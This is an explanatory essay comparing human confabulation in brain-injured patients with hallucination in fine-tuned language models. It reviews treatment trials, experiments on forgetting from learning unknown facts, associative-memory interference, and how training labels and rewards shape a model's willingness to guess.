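According to the gap-filling account, patients invent answers to cover gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. If so, they should confabulate wherever they have a gap. Researchers have tested this with questions that nobody could answer, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" or what the patient did on 13 March 1985. Nahum and colleagues asked 25 patients 15 questions about people, places and words that don't exist. The patients invented an average of 0.6 answers each, and 20 of them invented none. The spontaneous confabulators did not differ significantly from the rest. Exceptions are rare enough that Dalla Barba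 and a colleague published one as a case study, under the name "confabulatory hypermnesia".

Nahum and colleagues nevertheless think that gap-filling contributes to provoked confabulation. Patients who made up more answers about things that don't exist also gave more false answers in the interview, with a correlation of 0.69. But this figure depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both tests. Without him, the correlation in the published patient data is about 0.30, among only 14 people.

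Confabulating patients rarely invent answers about Princess Lolita, which also makes it unlikely that they simply have a low threshold for answering. If they did, they would guess about her too. More probably, a question about last night brings a familiar routine to mind, and the patient fails to reject it, while a question about Princess Lolita brings nothing to mind. The quick sense of never having come across something, which Nelson and Narens described in healthy people, seems to survive in most of these patients. They differ in this respect from a language model that supplies a birthday for someone it has no information about.

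Motivation might still influence which false memories patients produce. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, calls gap-filling theories outdated but notes that motivational ones have become popular again. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues found that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth, as if patients were improving their situation. The man who was planning his family's funeral is an exception. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gave Schnider's picture test to 19 healthy people, using pleasant and neutral photographs. When pictures first appeared in the second run, participants correctly rejected 96.2% of the pleasant ones and 96.7% of the neutral ones, and the brain signal associated with filtering was equally strong for both. Pleasant content therefore doesn't seem to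 get past this filter more easily. The experiment doesn't rule out that wishes affect what comes to mind in the first place or weaken some later check.

### Training patients to confabulate less

Attempts to treat confabulation should give the clearest evidence of whether training can change a general tendency to confabulate in people. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas et al., 2017) reports a test of one treatment on 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, and the other ten spent those weeks on a waiting list. In each session, patients learned 12 items, such as words, pictures, news stories or photographs from their own lives. They were asked to recall the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and could leave blanks. The therapist then pointed out every error and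 showed them the original item again, so that they had no reason to doubt the correction. She told them to pay more attention, think before answering, and leave a blank rather than guess.

Before and after the three weeks, both groups did three sessions without feedback. These used the same kinds of task as the treatment but different material. The average totals were as follows:

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting list, before | Waiting list, after |
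|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Blanks | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The drop in the treated group has an effect size of 2.85 on Cohen's d, a measure similar to Hedges' g. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Five patients from the waiting list later had the treatment and averaged 11.0 confabulations afterwards.

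Treated patients' correct answers rose by almost as much as their confabulations fell, and they left about as many blanks as before. Better checking alone should have produced more blanks, because a patient who rejects a false answer may have nothing to replace it with. The treatment probably also helped patients learn the material or search their memory for it properly.

Other tests give better evidence that checking improved. After treatment, 15 patients recalled about as many words from a standard list as before (an average of 1.9 out of 16, up from 1.6), but they added fewer wrong words (5.4, down from 11.8). When they had to recognize the words among others, their false alarms fell from 12.5 to 7.4, while their hits stayed about the same, at 12.6 and 13.2. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced hits as well as false alarms, so the patients had apparently become better at telling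 old words from new ones.

Patients also improved on tasks quite unlike the training. Before treatment, 11 of the 15 patients added things that weren't there, such as houses or rockets, when they drew a complex figure from memory. Afterwards, four did. False answers in an interview about their lives and general knowledge fell from 17.4 to 7.4. Because no untreated group repeated these tests, practice may explain part of the change. Relatives and therapists reported that all ten patients in the treatment group had acted on false ideas in daily life before treatment, and only one still did afterwards. All ten patients on the waiting list continued to do so.

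An earlier case study found something similar with training even less related to confabulation. Dayus and Van den Broek taught a man to press a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing. After 51 sessions he swore less and also confabulated less, although nobody had trained him on his confabulations. Because the study had only one patient, recovery over the same three months could explain the improvement.

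The Granada trial has serious weaknesses. The hospital's head of neuropsychology assigned patients by order of arrival, and later by where they lived, instead of at random. The therapist knew who was receiving treatment, and patients on the waiting list got no comparable attention from her. The researchers also analysed the first six patients in each group before deciding to recruit more, and they registered the trial only after they had the results. They say the effect lasted beyond 18 months, but they followed up only five patients, and just one of them at 18 months. Still, the difference between the groups is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The safest conclusion is that training on a small set of material can reduce confabulation on other material, and probably in other formats.

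Fine-tuning raises the opposite question of whether training can make confabulation more common. The trial offers only a hint. Patients on the waiting list confabulated more after three weeks and left fewer blanks, and Triviño and colleagues suspect that letting patients confabulate encourages them to do it again. But these patients took the same test twice, and the material may have felt familiar the second time. That would have made them more willing to answer without helping them answer correctly.

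### More than one kind of checking

It is not clear what the treated patients learned. Triviño and colleagues report that the patients were less certain of the few confabulations they still produced. McCormick and colleagues suggest that some patients who stop confabulating may still have the same false ideas but have learned to mistrust them. These patients would have regained the ability to check their memories while still producing false ones. Others might believe the ideas as firmly as ever but have learned not to mention them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask recovered patients to report everything that comes to mind and how sure they are of it.

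*Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009) distinguishes separate processes that can fail: a rapid "feeling of rightness" that comes before conscious thought, a slower conscious "editor", and control over whether a person acts on a memory. It argues that confabulation appears only when several memory-related processes fail together. This could explain why many people with damage to the relevant brain areas never confabulate.

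Patients' uneven performance supports a division like this, though not necessarily into these three parts. One confabulating patient did no worse than other people with frontal damage on tests of where a memory came from, so the deliberate source monitoring that these tests measure can't be the whole problem. Lists of related words, such as "hill", "valley" and "range", lead many healthy people to falsely remember "mountain" as well. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes make this mistake less often, yet confabulating patients with damage in the same area accept highly implausible statements about their own past.

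People with severe hippocampal damage show that checking can survive when memory for events is almost gone. The evidence that memory can survive when checking fails is weaker, because nearly all patients who confabulate spontaneously also have amnesia. Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848, remembered his visitors two weeks later. His mother said that he used to tell his nephews and nieces extraordinary stories about adventures he had never had, though he may just have been entertaining them. Better evidence comes from healthy volunteers who took L-DOPA, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. On a difficult version of Schnider's picture test, they made more false alarms than when they took a drug that blocks dopamine. The difference was specific to false alarms, so L-DOPA had apparently weakened their sense of what belonged to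 the present while leaving their memory for the pictures intact.

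## First view: fine-tuning damages stored knowledge

The simplest explanation for a fine-tuned model's new errors is that learning new facts has damaged its stored knowledge of some old ones. On this view, the model answers questions about those old facts wrongly, but its general tendency to confabulate has not increased.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that all four views have to explain. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on 6,142 short factual questions with their answers, and varied the share of questions that the model couldn't already answer correctly. As the model learned more of the new answers, it gave more wrong answers to other questions that it could answer correctly before fine-tuning.

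### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The researchers sorted the facts by asking the model each question many times before fine-tuning. They used ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples, and recorded the model's top answer to each prompt along with 16 answers drawn with some randomness. A fact counted as highly known if the top answer was right for all ten prompts, and as maybe known if it was right for some of them. It counted as weakly known if only the random answers were ever right, and as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. For example, PaLM 2-S always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the expected Hubbard County.

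This sorting seems to have worked, because no version of the fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

The model took much longer to learn the unknown facts than the known ones. Its score on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. With more training the model learned them too, and its score fell. A simple equation fits the results well:

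test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. A model should therefore score about 44% after learning a training set of known facts, and about 29% after learning one of unknown facts. When trained only on unknown facts, the model got 95.6% of the highly known test questions right at its early peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

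### New facts at the expense of old ones

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced this result in 2026 with newer models and stricter controls. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. The questions were about the country a place is in, a country's capital, and the language or country a creative work comes from. They kept another set of highly known facts out of the training to measure damage.

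In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from further training itself. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ended at about 85% with the unknown facts and 95 to 97% without them.

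Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely, dropping from 64% to 43% on maybe-known facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found no such pattern when it fine-tuned a model to match biological terms with their identifiers. The model forgot 24 of the 43 pairs it had known at the start, and neither a term's popularity nor a measure of hidden knowledge predicted which ones. But 43 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The model was 90% less likely to forget terms in the training set than terms outside it, so repeating old facts protects them.

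Kaplan and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage by updating only some parameters. Nearly all current language models contain two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one part of the text to another. Feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately, and earlier research suggests they hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Parameters updated | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
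|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward, input side only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward, output side only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

The more unknown facts the model learned, the more known facts it lost. When only its attention layers were updated, the model trained on the same 8,000 examples of answers it didn't know and learned the question format, but it kept its old facts. Training on such examples is therefore not enough by itself to cause the damage. The paper's accounts of how far this protection extends contradict each other. According to its discussion of the larger models, updating all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, and only updating a single type prevented it. The figures for the small model show no such difference.

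Freezing parameters is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For this case the researchers used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then continued on the full training set with the combined loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual penalty for giving the training answer a low probability. L_distill measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the saved copy's, and λ sets the weight of this term. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 90.8%, about two points below the peak. Methods that limited changes to the parameters rather than to the output probabilities ended between 78% and 84%.

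This result shows that the model could store both the old facts and the new ones. It also makes the damage seem less like an inevitable effect of fine-tuning.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the damage may also be small. The researchers trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82% to a peak of 87%, then fell to 79.5%. They emphasize the 7.4-point drop from the peak, but the model ended only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of about six answers on the 229 test questions.

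### Invented places that sound real

New facts might push out old ones because the model is running out of room to store them, or because they interfere with old facts that resemble them. Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations, and to test the idea that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer questions whether or not it has learned the answers.

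They used only one question, which country a place is in, and made up all the new places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country. The training sets contained between a thousand and a million of these facts, and the model learned every one of them in every condition.

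When the model was trained on a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on held-out known facts dropped 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers instead of names, accuracy dropped zero to four points, however many facts the model learned. If the model had been running out of storage capacity, it should have lost old facts in both cases. Training was otherwise identical, so a habit of answering should also have developed in both cases, unless such a habit can be limited to realistic names.

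The researchers also created two intermediate kinds of place name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with tokens from random identifiers. They then used cosine similarity to compare the original model's hidden states for all these names with its hidden states for real cities. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents the text the model has processed so far. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two such lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

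| New places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of known facts after learning 10,000 places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names built from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model forgot more when the new names were closer to real ones. The answers paired with those names made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels, fine-tuning on a million name-like places still led to a drop of 38 to 41 points, compared with about four for a million identifiers.

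Hidden states changed in the same way. During training on 10,000 name-like places, the hidden states for held-out real places drifted by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine similarity to their original values. With random identifiers, or with self-distillation on the name-like places, the drift stopped at about 5%. This smaller drift seems to come from learning the question format.

This is strong evidence that interference between similar names causes forgetting, but weaker evidence about how much forgetting to expect in practice, because developers don't fine-tune models on a million invented towns. Gekhman and colleagues had deliberately avoided invented facts, and they point out that new facts usually concern subjects already in the model's training data. A model may have learned, for instance, that there is a person named Barack Obama, but not where he was born. Teaching it his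 birthplace adds a fact about a familiar name instead of introducing a similar one, which might cause more forgetting or less.

### Why learning about Bergadena affects Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, which is something like a lookup table in which similar entries blur into each other.

Each subject x has a key k_x, the list of d numbers that represents its name inside the model. Each possible answer y has its own list of d numbers, u_y. The memory is a grid of numbers, W, built by adding up one product for every fact the model knows:

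W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ

Here f(x) is the stored answer for x. To answer a question about x, the memory gives each candidate answer a score,

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

and the highest score wins. Written out for Milan, the score is a sum over everything in the memory. The entry for Milan supports Italy at full strength. Every other entry supports its own answer too, with a strength that depends on how much its key overlaps with Milan's. Barcelona's entry, for example, gives Spain a little support as an answer about Milan. The model gets Milan right as long as Italy stays ahead, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin, m.

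Now the model trains on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to Greece. To reduce it, a training step raises the score of Greece and lowers the scores of the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the change to the memory is

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

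where ū is the average of all the answers' lists, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step has added Greece, subtracted what the model was predicting before, and attached the result to Bergadena's key.

Nobody has asked about Milan yet, but the scores for Milan use the same grid W. They change by

u_yᵀ ΔW k_Milan = η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

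The angle brackets stand for the overlap between two lists, which is their cosine similarity if every list, treated as a vector, has length one. The first factor in the product is the same for every city asked about, and the second is the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. If that overlap is 0.7, a step that raises the score of Greece by 0.10 for Bergadena also raises it by 0.07 for Milan. With a random identifier in place of Bergadena and an overlap of 0.1, the increase for Milan would be only 0.01.

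One such push is rarely enough to overcome Italy's lead. With many new places in many countries, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel out, but a random remainder is left over, and it grows with the number of facts. If ρ_j is the overlap between Milan and the new place number j, the typical size of this remainder depends on

S = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²

where M is the number of new places. The probability that the model forgets Milan is then roughly

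g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a function that falls as the value in brackets rises. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, with their overlap and with the learning rate, and decrease with the margin. This would explain why maybe-known facts, which presumably have small margins, are lost more often than highly known ones. It would also explain why self-distillation works better than limiting changes to the parameters. Self-distillation acts directly on the answers' scores, where the interference shows up. A limit on parameter changes treats a step that disturbs Milan the same as an equally large step that disturbs nothing.

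The derivation assumes that each new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers belongs to a held-out fact. Neither assumption held in the experiments, where thousands of places shared the same countries as answers. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed during fine-tuning, although the researchers' measurements show that the hidden states drift. They say the account can predict only which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

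Even this prediction fails when training sets differ in size. A million random identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, because no overlap can exceed 1. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of about four points and the name-like places caused a drop of ten. The most likely reason is that the researchers measured overlap by cosine similarity in the model's last layer, which is a poor measure of the overlap that matters. Hidden states there may be similar simply because they all represent places in the same kind of question. Interference could still explain the damage, but the formula needs a better measure of overlap before anyone can use it to predict the harm from a particular training set.

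### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

Zucchet and colleagues also attribute forgetting to interference in an associative memory. Their small model forgot facts it had learned about people within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people. When the model fills in someone's employer, its attention layers have to pick out the person's name from the earlier text. These attention patterns hardly changed while performance collapsed, so the fault probably lay in what the model retrieved rather than in how it located the name. They then trained a tiny network with no attention layers on 8,192 random pairs of keys and answers, and it showed the same sudden forgetting when they added new pairs.

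Fine-tuning a model on people who appeared only rarely in its original training data caused no sudden collapse, and the model's accuracy on these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The damage seems to come from adding new people to the model's stored knowledge, not from strengthening its weak knowledge of people already in the training data.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about attention. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on questions about invented people, some of whom it had already learned about. Training on unknown facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name when it answered, and the more its attention weakened, the more errors it made. Adding a small number of known facts late in the training restored much of the lost attention and accuracy. Differences in the models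 and training data could explain the disagreement, since Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on biographies, while Dang and colleagues took a model already trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned it on questions and answers. If attention is the problem, the old facts may still be intact, and the model fails to look them up.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, which Zucchet co-wrote, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the facts survive. They trained a model on two groups of invented people. The first group's hometowns, employers and other details came from one list of possible answers, and the second group's came from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from the second list.

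The model's accuracy on the first group quickly fell to 12%. It partly recovered, although the training data never mentioned these people again, and then declined slowly. Even at the lowest point, the model hadn't confused the people in the first group with each other. When the researchers considered only answers from the first list, the right one still ranked first for 86% of the facts, but the model often ranked answers from the second list above it.

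Questions about different people's hometowns are worded alike, so their keys have a large part in common. When all the new answers come from the second list, every training step pushes this common part towards that list, and the hidden states for all the old facts shift together. Subtracting the average shift from the answers' scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift starts to interfere with the new answers, so further training reverses most of it.

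The effect also appears in a model trained on ordinary text. OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters, correctly answered 87% of questions about real facts. After 80 steps of fine-tuning on data about invented people, it correctly answered 28%. The researchers then took each matrix of parameters, found the single direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most, and undid only that part of the change. Accuracy rose to 77%. Undoing a random change of the same size left accuracy at 28%. When they instead fine-tuned the model on data about real products and their manufacturers, accuracy fell to 55% after 400 steps and never recovered by itself, but the same edit raised it to 79%.

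Most of what OLMo 2 seemed to have forgotten was therefore still in its parameters, but this may not be true of the models that Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned. Their new facts had the same kinds of answers as their old ones, such as real countries, so there was no separate list for the model to shift towards. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both lists, they saw a slow, steady loss instead of a collapse and recovery. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the hidden states for old facts moved relative to each other, not just all together. The 15-point loss in their main experiment is therefore probably more like the slow loss, in which individual facts deteriorate. Applying the OLMo 2 edit to their models would test this.

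### Lost facts and unreachable facts

Even without damage from fine-tuning, models can fail to produce facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They then asked four questions about the same fact without the passage, using two wordings in each direction. For example, they could ask where Oasis played its first show and, in the other direction, which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it was right more than half the time on all four questions.

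The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

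The passage test is imperfect because a hundred words of context can help a model guess. The results for large models also may not apply to small ones like those in the fine-tuning experiments. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts.

Calderon and colleagues didn't test what fine-tuning does to stored facts, but an odd result from Kaplan and colleagues gives a hint. Their model got about 16% of weakly known facts right before fine-tuning and about 5% after training only on highly known facts, which was worse than after training that included unknown facts. New facts can't have overwritten anything here, because the training included none. The researchers suggest that practice on easy facts taught the model a way of retrieving them that works badly for hard ones. They accept that some of the forgetting in their other experiments may also be a failure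 to recall facts the model still has.

Failing to retrieve a stored fact is still a failure of memory, so this possibility changes the first view without refuting it. In Nelson and Narens's experiments, people could often tell that they would recognize an answer they couldn't recall. Similarly, a model that has kept a fact but can't produce it might contain some sign that its answer is wrong, which might be absent if the fact were lost. Researchers could find out which has happened by running the passage test on the same facts before and after fine-tuning.

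### Inventions that the scores don't count

Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination as narrowly as Kaplan and colleagues do, counting only errors on facts that the model used to know. This definition makes sense for measuring damage to memory, but it excludes what worries developers most, which is a model inventing answers about things it never knew. A third of the questions in the main test set (3,462 of 10,481) were about unknown facts. The models got nearly all of these wrong however they were trained, so the score would have been the same if fine-tuning had turned hesitant replies into confident inventions.

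The main experiments also resemble forced report, because every training example has an answer and none shows the model how to decline. So they can't show whether the model would withhold a doubtful answer if it could. Henry Molaison's case suggests that severe memory loss need not lead to invented answers.

A model might behave differently because an associative memory gives every possible answer a score, whatever the question, so one always ranks highest. An unfamiliar name overlaps a little with many familiar ones, so the memory returns a mixture of their answers. This could explain the overconfidence about unfamiliar people that Zucchet and colleagues found, and why it began when the model first learned about individuals. They suggest that the problem should get worse as a model learns about more people, because the names become more crowded and an unfamiliar one is harder to distinguish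 from the rest.

But the model's lower confidence about unfamiliar people could have helped it determine when to decline to answer. Damage to stored facts doesn't explain why a model would fail to use this information, or why fine-tuning would make it use less of it.

The first view also has some trouble explaining errors on distant subjects. Gekhman and colleagues tested their models on seven kinds of question that didn't appear in the training set. For instance, learning unknown facts about where places are could lead to more errors about who founded a company. The harm was smaller than on the kinds of question used in training, at up to 6 points compared with up to 14, but it followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. Interference could also produce a weaker effect on distant subjects, if company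 names overlap less with place names than place names do with each other. None of these studies tested essays or computer code, so they can't show whether the damage extends to those.

One last experiment by the same researchers shows how hard it is to separate lost facts from a learned habit. In a training set that was half unknown facts, they replaced the answer to every unknown one with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. With the replacements, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at the peak and after 50 passes. The researchers take this as a sign that the replacements prevent the damage. But the share of questions the model answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, so its correct answers fell from about 36% to 34% of all questions, roughly half the loss with the original answers. The first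 view predicts a smaller loss, because the model had no new facts to store. But the replacements also removed every example of answering without knowing, so a learned habit of answering would explain the smaller loss just as well.

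## Second view: fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering

Ordinary question-and-answer training shows a model thousands of questions, each followed by an answer. If the model lacks many of the facts in those answers, it may most easily learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one. On this view, fine-tuning changes how the model responds when it doesn't know the answer, without changing what it knows.

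People usually trace the idea to a lecture by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Schulman (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that training a model to copy example answers isn't enough to prevent hallucination. The right example depends on what the model already knows, which the person writing the examples can't see. An answer that teaches one model to report a fact it knows will teach a model that lacks the fact to guess. Writing "I don't know" everywhere would be no better, because it would teach the model to withhold things it knows.

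Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it scores answers that the model itself produces, and it can score a wrong guess lower than an admission of ignorance. But The Decoder reported that the scoring model OpenAI used at the time predicted only which of two answers was better, not by how much. That gives a model little help in learning when to stop guessing. The people who compared the answers also didn't always have the information to check them.

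### A lower threshold

On the second view, fine-tuning changes what Koriat and Goldsmith call control. It would lower the criterion for giving an answer but leave memory and monitoring unchanged.

Suppose a model's criterion for answering is 60%, and its best answers to two questions have a 90% and a 15% chance of being right. It answers the first question and declines the second. If fine-tuning lowers the criterion to 5%, the model gives the same answer to the first question but now also answers the second, probably incorrectly.

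The view therefore predicts that the fine-tuned model will answer more questions, both known and unknown, with little change in how well it distinguishes the two (its sensitivity, or d′). The view doesn't predict that the model will lose facts it previously gave with high confidence.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more exact account of what the model learns. Fine-tuning reduces a total penalty, added up over all the training examples. On familiar examples the model already connects the question with the answer, so it can improve quickly. On unfamiliar ones it has no such connection to use. It can still reduce the penalty by finding the one spread of responses that does best across all the unfamiliar questions together:

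P_unf = the P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target answer or the reward rule for example i, and L is the penalty. Kang and colleagues call P_unf a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. With the usual training penalty, the best blind guess gives each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. They hypothesize that the fine-tuned model falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

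They tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, half of them familiar to the model and half unfamiliar. In one training set, the target letters were spread evenly over the four options. In the other, the targets for the unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even set moved towards giving all four letters the same probability, while the other moved towards splitting its probability equally between B and C. That preference for B and C came from the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in training, since damaged knowledge wouldn't produce it.

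A second test used open trivia questions. The researchers put each question to the original model 12 times and counted the wrong answers, to measure how unfamiliar it was. They then fine-tuned three models:

| Answers in the training set | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Increasingly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
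| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know", much as on familiar questions |

The random set shows that a model learns to decline the right questions only if the "I don't know" examples in its training data are paired with questions whose answers it doesn't know, however many examples there are. The relabelled set also shows that Llama 2 contained some usable sign of unfamiliarity, since the model applied the label to new questions.

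The random set complicates the idea of a threshold, though. After training on it, the model's decision to answer no longer depended on whatever information it had about its own knowledge, which is different from having a higher or lower threshold. Sensitivity calculated from its answers alone would be near zero, and someone might conclude that the model couldn't distinguish what it knew from what it didn't, although the same original model could when trained with better-placed labels.

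Kang and colleagues got matching results from reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. For one model, "I don't know" also lost 3 points, and for another it cost nothing. If p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

If declining loses 3 points, answering gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above zero, but if declining loses nothing, that chance must be above 60%. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the penalty for declining guessed, while the one trained without it declined. The threshold for answering depended on the rewards, as it did for the students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study when a wrong answer cost them ten shekels.

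All these test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so they show little about how far the effect extends. The researchers also studied longer texts (biographies and plot summaries), where they focused mainly on the reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers during training. A reward model can also guess blindly when a statement is unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar statements in its own training were mostly true, it will rate unfamiliar statements as true and so reward invention. Training it on statements written by the model it was built from avoids this, because statements on unfamiliar matters are then mostly false.

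Models trained with this more cautious scorer made far fewer false statements than models with ordinary fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show by Jim Henson, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious scorer described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets.

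### Removing what the model doesn't know

If unknown facts in the training answers teach a model to guess, removing them should make it guess less. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,468 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. In its best method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each example answer into single claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be fine-tuned answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the example answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

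When asked for biographies of 500 people, Qwen refused 4 times after fine-tuning on the original examples and 252 times after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones. The published percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. OLMo 3 7B, another open model, changed less. Its refusals rose from 3 to 120, and its supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

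Becker and colleagues' main score for Qwen's biographies rose from 34 to 76, but this exaggerates the improvement because the score counts every refusal as a perfect biography. Without the refusals, the average share of supported claims rose from about 34% to about 52%. Even that comparison overstates the improvement, because most of the people the new model declined to write about were ones the earlier model got wrong.

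A further test paired answerable prompts with unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable prompts asked about invented concepts, some rested on a false premise, and some were real questions with a noun swapped for something that doesn't exist. The published scores give these approximate rates for Qwen:

| Unanswerable prompts | Training examples | Answerable prompts answered | Unanswerable prompts answered | d′ |
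|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | Original | 88% | 56% | 1.0 |
| Invented concepts | Rewritten | 73% | 34% | 1.0 |
| False premises | Original | 88% | 43% | 1.4 |
| False premises | Rewritten | 77% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Swapped nouns | Original | 76% | 49% | 0.7 |
| Swapped nouns | Rewritten | 53% | 21% | 0.9 |

Both rates fell in every comparison, while sensitivity rose slightly in one, fell slightly in another and stayed the same in the third. A higher threshold for answering would produce this pattern. The rewritten examples made the model more cautious without making it clearly better at telling which prompts had an answer. Some of the extra refusals of answerable prompts may have been justified, since a question can have an answer that a small model doesn't know.

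Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims directly. Their three training sets used the same prompts, and each contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in the mix of known and unknown factual claims in the answers.

| Known share of factual claims in the training answers | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
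| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

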